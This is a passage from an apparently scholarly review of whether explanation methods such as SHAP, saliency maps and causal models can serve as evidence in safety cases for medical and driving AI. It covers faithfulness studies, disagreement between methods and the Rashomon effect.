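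Ward and Habli illustrate the pattern with a DeepMind system for diagnosing eye disease. One network turns a scan of the retina into a map of its tissues, and a second turns the map into a diagnosis and a referral. Clinicians can inspect the map, which is already a normal step in their work. Ward and Habli regard the arrangement as faithful because clinicians see the system's actual structure, even though neither network comes with an explanation.

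The second network uses the tissue map as input, which gives the map an advantage over a heat map produced after the diagnosis. A clinician who finds a mistake in the tissue map has found a mistake in the information behind the diagnosis. The clinician still cannot see how the second network uses the map. Hawkins and colleagues suggest showing clinicians the maps without the diagnoses to check that the clinicians can interpret them. Even then, the second network would need its own tests.

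Ward and Habli also warn that post-hoc methods can mislead even when they match the model's outputs closely. The methods may not capture causal relationships, and a small change in the input may change their results a great deal. They provide no way to choose between very different explanations that match the model equally well. An assessor could therefore face conflicting explanations even when only one model has been trained.

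### Explanations in hospital safety files

*Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025) proposes a way to put explanations into documents that Britain's National Health Service (NHS) already uses. The NHS standards for health software, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for organisations that deploy it, require a hazard log and a clinical safety case, but neither defines how to document a machine-learning model's reasoning.

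Gigiu, a nurse and independent researcher, would keep the existing documents and add explanations at five checkpoints: hazard identification, validation, clinical evaluation, risk control and monitoring after release. For example, attribution scores for the whole model would go into the hazard log, and explanations of individual cases would support the validation evidence. After release, staff would watch for changes in the explanations that might require retraining or review.

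A simulated warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, illustrates the process. SHAP attributes much of the model's output to age and white blood cell count, and too little to lactate and breathing rate. The safety team records the hazard that the system may miss patients with unusual symptoms. Developers then add data and retrain the model. The new SHAP scores look better balanced, and the team files them in the safety case as validation evidence.

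The explanation is useful at the start because it identifies a hazard that average accuracy might have hidden. It is less persuasive at the end. The hazard was that the system would miss certain patients, so the safety team needs to know how many of those patients the retrained model detects, which better-balanced scores don't show.

Gigiu treats explanations as "corroborative rather than conclusive" and recommends using them alongside tests of performance, bias and safety, and reporting how stable the explanations are. When Gigiu proposed this framework, nobody had tried it in a live NHS setting.

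### What certification experts expect

For *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*, Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024) put this question to 15 experts who work on AI and its certification. They held the interviews between January and March 2024, and all the experts were from or living in Germany, Austria or Switzerland. The paper gives few details about their jobs, to protect their anonymity, but it rates their knowledge of certification and of AI, including explanation methods. In each field, 13 of the 15 scored at least 3 out of 4.

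The experts had seen explanations help developers. In one project, explanations exposed errors in an image application, and in another they revealed bias in a system that handled text. Some projects had failed, often because the explanations were too complicated for their intended users.

The experts had lower expectations for certification. Three expected explanations to have a low impact, three low to medium, eight medium and one medium to high. Even supporters generally saw explanations as one small piece of evidence alongside testing, formal verification and human inspection.

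One reason was that, according to almost all the experts, nobody can truly measure explainability, or at least not without user studies. Fresz and colleagues note that ISO 21448 recommends analysing interpretability and that developers can make this a pass-or-fail test, but a certifier would still need to know what counts as a pass. The experts also knew that explanation methods can disagree about the same decision. Many developers nevertheless choose SHAP because it is free and easy to use.

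Two experts raised probably the most serious objection, which is that an honest manufacturer could submit a false explanation as evidence without knowing it. Certifiers currently check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the standard and assume the evidence is correct. Either the manufacturer would have to guarantee the explanation, which Fresz and colleagues consider hardly possible with current methods, or the certifier would need enough expertise to check how the manufacturer produced it.

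These opinions come from a small group that the researchers recruited through their own networks and interviewed before ISO/PAS 8800 appeared. But the objection about false evidence does not depend on how many experts share it. It also helps explain why experts can welcome a method in development, where the next test will usually expose a misleading explanation, but doubt the same method in certification.

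### Matching the explanation to the question

Even a perfectly faithful explanation may not provide the information a safety case needs. *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026) examines whether each kind of explanation of a self-driving car could in principle contain the information that a safety standard requires, regardless of how well an engineer produces it.

They rely on a distinction by the computer scientist Judea Pearl between three levels of causal question:

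- Association: how often does the car brake when there is a crossing ahead? Someone can answer this by counting cases in recordings.
- Intervention: how often would the car brake if someone painted a crossing on the road? This requires an experiment, or a causal model with enough assumptions to replace one.
- Counterfactual: the car braked for this pedestrian at this crossing. Would it have braked if the pedestrian had not been there?

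The first question concerns P(brake | crossing) and the second P(brake | do(crossing)), where "do" means that somebody deliberately adds the crossing. The two can differ considerably. If pedestrians tend to gather at crossings, a car that responds only to people will still brake more often where there are stripes, but painting stripes on an empty road would have no effect on it. If people and stripes always appear together in the recordings, we cannot use them to distinguish this car from one that brakes for stripes.

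Priyadershi and colleagues derive 19 criteria from AMLAS, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 26262. They group the criteria into seven stages, from hazard identification to accident investigation, and use them to judge six kinds of explanation: SHAP, GradCAM (a type of saliency map), counterfactual explanations, structural causal models, causal tracing and reasoning traces. A structural causal model consists of variables, arrows that show which variables affect which others, and equations for the effects.

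A method gets two points for each criterion its type of output satisfies, one for each it partly satisfies and none for the rest. Hazard identification has four criteria, so the maximum is eight points. Under these criteria, the explanation should contain a directed chain from a condition to a hazardous behaviour, state the size of the effect, control for confounding (other factors that could produce a misleading association), and list the conditions that trigger the hazard.

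The first criterion is whether an explanation can represent a causal chain, such as glare leading to a missed pedestrian and then to a failure to brake. SHAP fails because it produces a ranked list, which doesn't show what causes what. A counterfactual explanation partly meets the criterion because it may imply one such chain at a time. A structural causal model meets it because it specifies causal links by definition.

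Across all four criteria, the structural causal model scores 8 out of 8. The best non-causal method, the counterfactual explanation, scores 3, a gap of (8 − 3) / 8, or 62.5 percent. Priyadershi and colleagues call causal methods necessary at any stage where the gap is at least 30 percent. Accident investigation and data management also meet this threshold, with gaps of 50 percent each. At the other four stages, non-causal methods do at least as well, and SHAP is acceptable for safety requirements and verification.

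Counterfactual explanations score low, despite sharing a name with Pearl's highest level, because they usually concern only the model's inputs and output. They need not describe how glare on a real road affects the camera and then the car. SHAP has a similar limitation. Jia and colleagues class it as a perturbation method, meaning that it works by altering inputs, so it arguably does more than record associations. But it only explains how a model responds to its inputs and leaves out how the world produces them.

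The scores do not measure whether an explanation is true. Priyadershi and colleagues acknowledge that a causal model with the wrong arrows still gets the full score for including arrows. They describe a suitable type of output as necessary but not sufficient.

The scores warrant caution because all four researchers work for NVIDIA, which supplied the driving system and the data for their test, and because they did the scoring themselves. They say that the criteria are independent of NVIDIA's products, and they propose that outside raters repeat the scoring.

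More depends on how Priyadershi and colleagues read the word "cause". Where a standard calls for causal evidence, they take it to mean evidence at the intervention level of Pearl's causal hierarchy or above. An engineer might take the same clause to require a well-reasoned account of how a fault leads to harm. A developer could then combine a ranked list with test results and an engineer's written analysis, and the advantage of causal models would shrink. Priyadershi and colleagues accept that other readings would make the criteria more neutral between methods. They also say that the criteria on effect size and confounding formalise what the clauses imply rather than directly following the wording.

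They check that their verdicts hold when any single score changes by one step, and the gap for hazard identification stays at 50 percent or more. But a looser reading of "cause" would probably change several scores at once. If it raised the counterfactual explanation by one point on three of the four criteria, the score would go from 3 to 6 and the gap would fall to 25 percent, below their threshold. The conclusion that hazard identification *requires* causal explanations therefore depends on how they read the standards, although their observation that a ranked list contains no chain of events holds regardless.

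### The driving test

Priyadershi and colleagues tried three of the six methods on 1,996 real driving clips. They disturbed the images in seven ways (extra brightness, darkness, noise, fog, motion blur, rain and a blocked sensor) at several strengths. The driving system produced a planned path and a reasoning trace, and the researchers measured how far each disturbance moved the path.

They focused on silent failures, in which the end of the path moved by more than a metre but the reasoning trace stayed the same. SHAP scores for individual cases placed the active disturbance among the top five factors in 52.9 percent of matched silent failures. These scores came from a model that predicted how far the path would move, and it explained only about 12 percent of the variation on new clips. The 52.9 percent therefore applies to one rather weak setup and doesn't show how well SHAP would do in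 others.

The structural causal model had scored full marks for hazard identification, but the version fitted to these data recovered only three of the seven disturbances: brightness, darkness and noise. With a less strict statistical threshold, it also recovered fog, but it still missed motion blur, rain and the blocked sensor, all of which affected the path. The researchers attribute the misses to the statistical test they used to find the arrows.

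In one clip, the car was approaching a stop signal at low speed when extra brightness moved its planned path by 32 metres. SHAP ranked brightness eighth. The causal model was given a label for the active disturbance, but the anomaly it detected was a symptom later in the chain. When the researchers tried to infer the original cause from such later signals across the data, they were right 30.4 percent of the time, slightly less than the 30.8 percent they would have achieved by always guessing the most common cause.

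A much simpler method recovered all seven disturbances. The researchers compared the path planned for each clean clip with the paths planned for its disturbed versions. They describe this as a correlational screen, but it was an experiment, because they applied the disturbances themselves and could compare results for the same clip. Its results are therefore interventional evidence about the driving system. They show that brightness changed the path, and by how much, but not how the change in brightness led to the wrong path inside the network. An assessor could use this evidence without first having to trust an explanation.

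## Do explanation methods correctly report what a single model computes?

An explanation can have the right form for a safety case and still be false. This is easiest to check for a single model with fixed weights, because a question such as "does the output depend on this sensor?" then has a definite answer that researchers can compare with the explanation.

### How SHAP divides the credit

SHAP treats a model's inputs, or features, as members of a team and divides the credit for the output among them. It uses a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing the winnings of a cooperative game. The score of feature *i* is

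φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

- F is the set of all features, and |F| is how many there are.
- S is a group of features that leaves out *i*. The sum (Σ) runs over every such group, including the empty one.
- v(S) is the model's average output when only the values of the features in S are known.
- v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) is the change in that average when the value of *i* becomes known too.
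- The fraction is a weight. If someone revealed the features one at a time in random order, it would be the probability that exactly the features in S came before *i*.

The scores of all the features add up to the model's output in this case minus its average output. A model with 30 features has more than 500 million groups S for each feature, so software usually estimates the scores.

The formula doesn't specify how to calculate v(S), because the model needs a value for every input, including those outside S. Interventional SHAP fills in the missing values from their usual range, regardless of the known values. Conditional SHAP fills in only values that occur together with the known ones.

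Suppose a car has two obstacle sensors, A and B, which always agree and each read 1 half the time. The model outputs A's reading and never uses B's. Both sensors now read 1, so the model outputs 1.

| What is known | Average output, interventional | Average output, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B = 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| A = 1 and B = 1 | 1 | 1 |

The variants differ only in the third row. If we know that B reads 1, we also know that A does, so the conditional average is 1. The interventional calculation ignores this connection and lets A vary freely. With two features, each weight is ½, so the scores are:

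- Interventional: A gets ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 0.5) = 0.5, and B gets ½(0.5 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.
- Conditional: A gets ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25, and B gets the same.

Both calculations are correct. Interventional SHAP credits the sensor that the model reads, while conditional SHAP credits any sensor whose reading helps predict the output. But an assessor who took the conditional scores to mean that the car uses both sensors would think it had a backup, when in fact the car would miss every obstacle if A failed.

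Interventional SHAP gives the right answer here, but it has to run the model on input combinations that never occur, such as A = 0 with B = 1. This is harmless for a model this simple, but a neural network may behave oddly on inputs unlike any in its training data, and the scores will then partly reflect that behaviour. An assessor who finds "SHAP scores" in a safety case therefore needs to know which variant the developer used.

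### Irrelevant features with high scores

Shapley scores can mislead even when the inputs are unrelated to each other. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) studies models in which every combination of inputs is equally likely, so the two variants give identical scores.

One of their examples has three inputs, each 0 or 1. The first is a switch. When it is 1, the model copies the second input, and when it is 0, the model copies the third. If the inputs are 1, 0, 1, the model copies the second input and outputs 0, and changing the third input would not change the output. Yet the third input's exact Shapley score is 1/8, because the formula also averages over cases where the first input is unknown, and the third input does matter in some of those.

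Huang and Marques-Silva call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features whose current values guarantee the output. They checked all 65,536 possible models with four on/off inputs. In 61.72 percent of these models, an irrelevant feature had a larger score than a relevant one in at least one of the 16 possible cases, but the problem affected at most about 10 percent of all cases across the models. It was often more common in decision trees they built from six small public datasets, where it affected between 3.1 and 59.4 percent of cases.

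*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such misranking can occur with any number of on/off inputs. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) also gives examples of it in models with continuous inputs and outputs, including one whose output never jumps.

These results concern exact scores, but developers usually report estimates. Huang and Marques-Silva compared the SHAP software with exact calculations in 3,200 cases and found that it ranked the features in the same order in only 3.53 percent of them. Some mismatches could be trivial swaps between nearly equal scores, but in about 70 percent of the cases, more than four pairs of features were in the wrong order.

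A defender of SHAP can reply that Shapley scores divide average influence among features and were never meant to identify which features guarantee an output. I think this describes the formula fairly, but it also means an assessor can't conclude from a high score that the model used that feature in this case, or from a score of zero that the feature was irrelevant.

### What a score reveals about nearby inputs

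An assessor often wants to know what the model would do if an input changed a little, for example if a pedestrian were slightly closer. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024) proves that a large family of attribution methods cannot in general answer such questions.

Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a chosen set of reference inputs, called the baseline. A method is linear if, for any model that adds together a separate function of each input, it gives each input the score it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two popular methods, have both properties.

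Complete methods can give the same score to models that behave differently, even when the models have only one input. Suppose a car's braking depends only on how fast it is approaching an obstacle. It brakes at 0.8 of full force at the current speed and at an average of 0.3 over the reference speeds. Any complete method must then give speed a score of 0.5, the difference between the two. The score would be the same for a model that brakes harder when the speed rises slightly and for one that brakes more gently, which would be dangerous.

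Bilodeau and colleagues prove this for models with many inputs. Take any two ways the output might respond to a small change in a feature, such as rising and falling. For any score, a sufficiently flexible class of models contains one model that responds in the first way and another that responds in the second, both with that score. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough. Someone who has only the scores must therefore satisfy

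specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Here sensitivity is the guaranteed probability of recognising one of the behaviours when it is present, and specificity is the guaranteed probability of recognising the other when it is present. Tossing a coin already reaches the limit, with 0.5 for each. So the assessor of the ventilator network could not have relied on even a signed SHAP score to determine whether slightly deeper sedation makes the network more or less likely to predict that a patient is ready.

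As a worst-case result, the theorem shows that misleading models exist but not that training tends to produce them. For some simple models, such as linear ones, the scores do reveal the behaviour. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets (five tabular and three image) and used the scores to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to small changes in that feature.

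SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that examine only the model's immediate response sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images. The image result is less worrying than it looks because the researchers changed one pixel at a time, while an assessor cares about whole objects.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares the SHAP scores of 116 features inside a language model with the effects of changing those features. The scores' correlation with the size of the effect was about 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement. Their correlation with the direction of the effect was indistinguishable from zero.

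### Do saliency maps depend on the model?

A saliency map can look convincing simply because it traces the objects in a picture, even if it doesn't show what the model computes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced a test for this that many researchers still use. The test replaces a trained image network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, which destroys what the network learned. If a map reflects what the network learned, it should then change drastically.

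Maps from two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, barely changed. They also resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines shapes and uses no trained model. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised much of the network, but the pattern of positive and negative scores had changed completely, which someone judging by eye could have missed.

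Later work has complicated the verdicts of *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the results depend on the images and the task. Guided Backpropagation passed when tested on purpose-made pictures containing several objects. *qZACH-ViT* (2026), on a network for medical images, adds that the verdict can depend on how researchers measure similarity. After randomisation, one type of map appeared to fail clearly on a common measure, with a similarity of 0.963 to the original, but the tenth of the image it marked as most important overlapped with the original's by only 0.109, about what chance would produce.

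Passing this test also shows only that a map changes along with the weights, and so depends on the model in some way. The map may still describe the model badly.

### Do explanations reveal hidden faults?

A more practical test is to plant a fault and see whether explanations expose it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, ran this test on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class, so that networks learned to rely on it. To confirm that the networks did, they added the same feature to other images and checked that the prediction changed.

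The maps highlighted a visible tag whether or not the network relied on it. The researchers compared each map with an ideal one that marked only the tag, using a measure on which unrelated images score close to 0. The maps scored between 0.47 and 0.88 for networks that relied on the tag, and between 0.41 and 0.81 for networks that did not. None of the methods reliably revealed a blurred background.

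They also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model for use. Participants who did not know what fault to look for gave the faulty model a median rating of 4 without explanations and 3 with them, so the explanations made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model. Among participants who had been warned about the fault, only those using a method that tests for a named concept, such as stripes, gave the model a median rating below 3. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) uses a different measure and disputes the more pessimistic reading, arguing that some explanations may reveal faults nobody has anticipated.

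The strongest recent evidence casts doubt on whether explanation methods correctly report what a model computes. For *Feature salience* (2026), Clark, Oliveira and colleagues trained networks to tell cats from dogs using 9,600 photographs. In one version of the data, 80 percent of the dogs and 20 percent of the cats had a translucent watermark, so it helped to identify dogs. In another, half of the dogs and half of the cats had it, so it did not help. A third version had no watermarks. The researchers trained 25 networks on each version.

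The networks that could use the watermark to tell cats from dogs did so. They scored 0.92 (0.5 is chance) on test images where the watermark followed the same pattern as in training, but only 0.79 when it was equally common on cats and dogs. Networks trained with the useless watermark scored about 0.89 on both sets of test images.

Five attribution methods, including a version of SHAP, nevertheless highlighted the watermark in all three groups. Whether a test image contained a watermark explained more than 45 percent of the variation in the importance the methods assigned to that area, while the version of the data used for training explained at most 3 percent. An engineer who saw a highlighted watermark would have learned very little about whether the network relied on it.

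There are reasons not to generalise too far from the results on cats and dogs. Clark and colleagues discarded the plus and minus signs of the scores, and those signs were what changed when researchers randomised networks in 2018. Some of the highlighting may also have been faithful, since networks trained without watermarks did somewhat worse on images that had one. But this is less likely for the networks trained with the useless watermark, because their accuracy hardly depended on it.

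The result also casts doubt on some well-known successes. In 2019, researchers used an attribution method to show that a horse classifier relied on a photographer's watermark. Clark and colleagues tested the same method with the same settings and found that it highlighted watermarks whether or not they were informative. The classifier may still have relied on the watermark, but the attribution map alone was weaker evidence of this than it appeared.

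### Disagreement between methods, and between tests of methods

Explanation methods often disagree in practice, which limits how far developers can rely on what several methods agree on. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly use explanations, and 21 of them had run into conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One described a refused loan for which two explanations differed on whether bankruptcy had counted for or against the refusal.

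Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets and found that they often disagreed about which features mattered most, in what order and in which direction. In a separate study, they showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86 percent of responses, the participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do. This matters for certification because a developer with several explanations to choose from may submit the most reassuring one without intending to deceive.

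Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, as with the two sensors. Agreement also doesn't prove that methods are correct, since all five methods in the watermark experiment highlighted the same area.

Measures of which explanation is more faithful can also conflict. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that three common measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. One, sufficiency, measures whether the model gives the same output when it receives only the features in the explanation. Another, comprehensiveness, measures whether the output changes when someone removes those features.

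Suppose a car brakes if either its camera or its radar detects a pedestrian, and both detect one. An explanation that names only the camera scores perfectly on sufficiency, because the camera alone makes the car brake, but fails on comprehensiveness, because the car would still brake without the camera.

Even a single measure can give different results depending on how researchers remove a feature. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested saliency methods on a network that classifies breast MRI scans. They deleted the parts of each scan that a saliency map marked as most important and recorded how quickly the network's confidence fell. A lower score means confidence fell faster, and so the map is better.

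When Poolpol and colleagues painted the deleted parts of images black, the established method Grad-CAM scored 0.347 and deletion in random order scored 0.355, so Grad-CAM's map seemed almost worthless. When they made the network ignore the deleted parts instead, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and random deletion 0.512, so the map seemed quite good. They prefer the second approach because black patches create images unlike anything in the training data. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) also shows that rankings of attribution methods depend heavily on what replaces the deleted features.

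The breast MRI study used one network, which was right only 57 percent of the time, so its ranking of methods may not hold elsewhere. But it gives reason not to judge a map's faithfulness by how plausible it looks. For malignant cases, most of the maps tied to a particular diagnosis highlighted the tumour, yet their faithfulness scores differed substantially.

### Choosing a method that suits the question

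Supporters of explanations can accept most of these results and reply that researchers have often expected too much from a single score. Bilodeau and colleagues themselves recommend defining the task precisely, after which a simple method may be enough. For example, the gradient directly measures how the output responds to a tiny change in one input. In the case of the two sensors, an assessor could use interventional SHAP to find out which one the model uses.

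Shanklin and colleagues apply similar reasoning to measures of faithfulness. They say an auditor has to justify what the explanation claims about the model, which comparisons would test that claim, and how to combine the results. For a pedestrian detector, the claim might be that the car brakes because of the person and not the crossing. Scenes with only one of the two would test this. Averaging the results might be a poor choice, because it could hide a few scenes in which the car failed to brake.

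Researchers can also test explanation methods on models whose workings they already know. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) provides a collection of such models, each with one type of behaviour, such as two inputs that cancel each other out. If a method fails on a simple case, engineers have good reason not to use it for models that may behave the same way. Success is less informative, because a real network may combine behaviours that the collection does not include. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a benchmark for tabular data, found no method that was best in every setting.

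### Bounding the error

Developers can answer some questions without attribution by querying the model many times. Bilodeau and colleagues consider testing whether ten pixels, such as those in a watermark, affect a model's output. The test makes small random changes to the pixels and is positive only if the output changes by more than a set amount.

If the output can never change faster than the inputs do, about 20,000 queries are enough to detect a meaningful dependence more than 90 percent of the time, with no false alarms. In this example, a dependence is meaningful if a 5 percent change in the pixels can move the output by more than 1 percent.

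A known error rate is much more useful to an assessor than a heat map. But the developer has to establish the limit on how fast the output can change, and the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features. The test is practical for checking a suspected watermark, but not for checking every possible pattern in a video frame.

### Explanations with logical guarantees

Logic-based explanations offer a stronger guarantee. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of features whose current values determine the output, whatever values the other features take. For the model with a switch, given the inputs 1, 0, 1, the explanation is "the switch is 1 and the second input is 0". Any input that meets those two conditions will produce 0, including untested inputs. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that could change the output if allowed to vary.

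These explanations resemble the written rules that reviewers check in ordinary software, but each covers only the cases that match it. The guarantee also covers only what the model does, so a classifier that relies on snow would still be wrong even if the explanation were correct.

The main drawback of logic-based explanations is computing time. Programs can find them quickly for decision trees and some other simple models, but for many other models the problem is computationally hard. For an image, the guaranteed set might also contain so many pixels that a person could learn little from it.

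The same approach can repair Shapley scores. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) traces the misranking to the choice of v(S) and proposes alternatives that are at least as hard to compute exactly. In the version Létoffé and colleagues use, v(S) is 1 if the features in S guarantee the output and 0 otherwise, so irrelevant features always score zero.

Their tool, nuSHAP, estimates these scores. It took an average of 49 seconds per image on handwritten digits, compared with 281 seconds for the usual SHAP software. The two tools' top features overlapped a good deal on a small dataset of iris flowers (0.84 out of 1 on average), but hardly at all on the digits.

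nuSHAP achieves that speed for complex models by checking the guarantee only against a sample of inputs. A set of features that fixes the output throughout the sample may not fix it for an input outside the sample, so the assessor loses the guarantee that made logic-based explanations attractive.

### What an assessor may infer

A plausible explanation supports a safety claim only if a faulty model would probably have produced a different one. Suppose an assessor is 80 percent confident that a pedestrian detector is sound, and that a saliency method produces a sensible map for 95 percent of sound detectors and 90 percent of faulty ones. After seeing a sensible map, the assessor should still be only about 81 percent confident. If only 10 percent of faulty detectors produced sensible maps, confidence should rise to about 97 percent.

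The developer would therefore need to show how often the method catches faults in models of this kind, for example by planting faults in copies of the detector. But that rate would apply only to the kinds of fault planted. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) points out that attribution methods can miss some kinds of fault altogether, such as undue sensitivity to geometric changes in an image.

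An implausible explanation can be more informative, even when it comes from the same weak method. With the original numbers, an implausible map would raise the probability that the detector is faulty from 20 percent to 33 percent, which is far from proof but a good reason to investigate. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports that such audits have repeatedly uncovered faults in models with high accuracy.

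The assessor should not reject a model because of a strange map alone, since the map may be wrong rather than the model, but the developer should check the map before dismissing it as noise. If it highlights the stripes of a crossing, engineers can remove only the stripes from the image and see whether the detector still finds the pedestrian.

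## Why can equally good models have different explanations?

Two equally accurate models might work differently, so even an explanation method that was always right could give different explanations for them. For example, one pedestrian detector might rely on the person, and another on the crossing stripes that always appeared with people in the training images.

To judge how much this Rashomon effect matters for a particular safety case, an assessor needs to know which models count as equally good and how far they can differ.

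### Which models count as equally good?

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define the Rashomon set as all the models in a given class whose error is within a chosen tolerance of a reference model's:

R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f_ref) + ε }

- F is the class of models under consideration.
- L(f) is the expected error of model f on new cases from the same source as the data.
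- f_ref is the reference model.
- ε is the tolerance.

The class determines which alternatives a developer considers. For a pedestrian detector, it might contain every neural network with the same structure, or several kinds of model. Widening the class can only add models to the set, so a developer who keeps it narrow may find little disagreement because the class leaves out the models that disagree. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers, criticises much of the formal work for fixing both the class and the processed data. Developers also choose how to collect and clean the data, often by convention or arbitrarily, and a different choice could have led to a different model.

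Fisher and colleagues suggest that the reference be a rule already in use, such as a hospital flowchart for predicting how badly someone is injured. The best model in the class can't be the reference because nobody knows which one it is. Any other reference from the class has at least as much error as the best model, so the set around it includes the whole set around the best model. Using such a reference therefore errs towards counting too many models as good.

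The tolerance is harder to justify. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) recommends making it large enough that the set probably includes the model that will perform best in use, which may not be the one that scored best on a finite set of data. For example, if a test can only establish a detector's error rate to within half a percentage point, the developer has little reason to exclude a model whose measured error rate is 0.3 points higher.

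*Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) reports that the amount of disagreement between good models varies considerably with the performance measure used to define "good". Ganesh and colleagues allow several measures at once, each with its own tolerance. This suits safety cases, because two detectors can have the same overall error while one misses more pedestrians and the other raises more false alarms.

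### The number of models and their predictions

*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) separates three properties of a Rashomon set: how many good models it contains, how much their predictions differ, and how much they differ in the inputs they use.

The Rashomon ratio, a common measure of the size of the set of good models, is the share of all candidate models that fall within the tolerance. A high ratio doesn't necessarily mean that the good models differ much, because they could all be near-copies of one another. Apicella and colleagues trained pools of 100 networks and varied one source of randomness at a time. Varying the starting weights often produced fewer good models than varying the order of the training examples, but the good models from varied starting weights disagreed more in their predictions.

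*Equally Good, Yet Different* (Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues, 2026) compared two tools that build models automatically, AutoGluon and H2O, on 28 datasets. H2O produced smaller Rashomon sets (sets of models that perform about equally well), but the models in them differed more in their predictions and in how their inputs ranked by importance. An assessor therefore cannot infer from the number of good models how much their explanations will vary.

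Marx and colleagues provide two measures of predictive multiplicity, meaning disagreement between good models about particular cases. Both compare the reference model with its rivals in the Rashomon set:

- Ambiguity is the share of cases for which at least one rival gives a different prediction.
- Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that would change if the developer switched to a single rival.

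For n cases x₁ to xₙ, with 1[…] equal to 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise, the definitions are

ambiguity = (1/n) Σᵢ max_f 1[f(xᵢ) ≠ f_ref(xᵢ)]

discrepancy = max_f (1/n) Σᵢ 1[f(xᵢ) ≠ f_ref(xᵢ)]

The formulas for ambiguity and discrepancy differ only in where the maximum is taken. The competing model can change from case to case in ambiguity but must be the same for every case in discrepancy.

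Marx and colleagues give an example with 100 cases and two yes/no inputs. The correct answer is "yes" when exactly one input is present. They allow only linear classifiers, which add up weighted inputs and compare the total with a threshold. No linear classifier can get all four combinations right, and four of them tie for best:

| Inputs present | Cases | Correct answer | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
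|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 25 | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Second only | 25 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| First only | 25 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both | 25 | No | Yes | No | No | No |

Each model is wrong on 25 cases. Any two of them disagree on 50 of the 100 cases, so the discrepancy is 50 percent. But on every case, at least one other model disagrees with model A, so the ambiguity is 100 percent. Every prediction therefore depends on which of the four models the developer picked.

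Real data can produce the same pattern in a milder form. Marx and colleagues used records of 5,380 people to fit the most accurate linear classifier they could for predicting who would be arrested again. It was wrong for about a third of them. They then searched for other classifiers with an error rate at most one percentage point higher. One of these changed 17 percent of the predictions, and 44 percent of people would have had their prediction changed by at least one of them.

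Their search covered every linear classifier. When they instead trained 1,100 models with standard software, they found a discrepancy of only 7 percent and an ambiguity of 10 percent. A developer who retrains a model many times may therefore find disagreement, but not finding any doesn't prove there is none.

A stricter definition of "good" may not remove the disagreement either. Marx and colleagues tried to break the ties by also minimising the difference in accuracy between ethnic groups, but 102 competing models were still within one percent of the best on that criterion.

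These figures would be much lower for a very accurate model. If two models give different yes/no answers to the same case, one of them must be wrong, so the number of disagreements cannot exceed the two models' errors added together. This gives the bound

discrepancy ≤ 2 × (reference model's error) + ε

For a detector that is wrong in 1 percent of cases, with a tolerance of half a percentage point, the discrepancy can be at most 2.5 percent. This limit is reassuring about predictions for cases like those in the data, but it does not show which inputs the models use or what they would do on a road where pedestrians and crossing stripes no longer appeared together.

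### How much a good model can rely on one input

Two of the arrest models show that equally accurate models can give the same inputs different weights. Both had a training error of 32.7 percent and a test error of 33.4 percent. The first gave a weight of 0.5 to being 25 or younger and 16.4 to having at least two prior offences. In the second, those weights were 10.3 and 19.8. It would be correct to say that being young hardly mattered in the first model, but false to say so of the second.

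Fisher and colleagues measure this difference with model reliance. To find out how much a model relies on an input, they shuffle that input's values between cases, so that it no longer carries information about the answer, and compare the errors:

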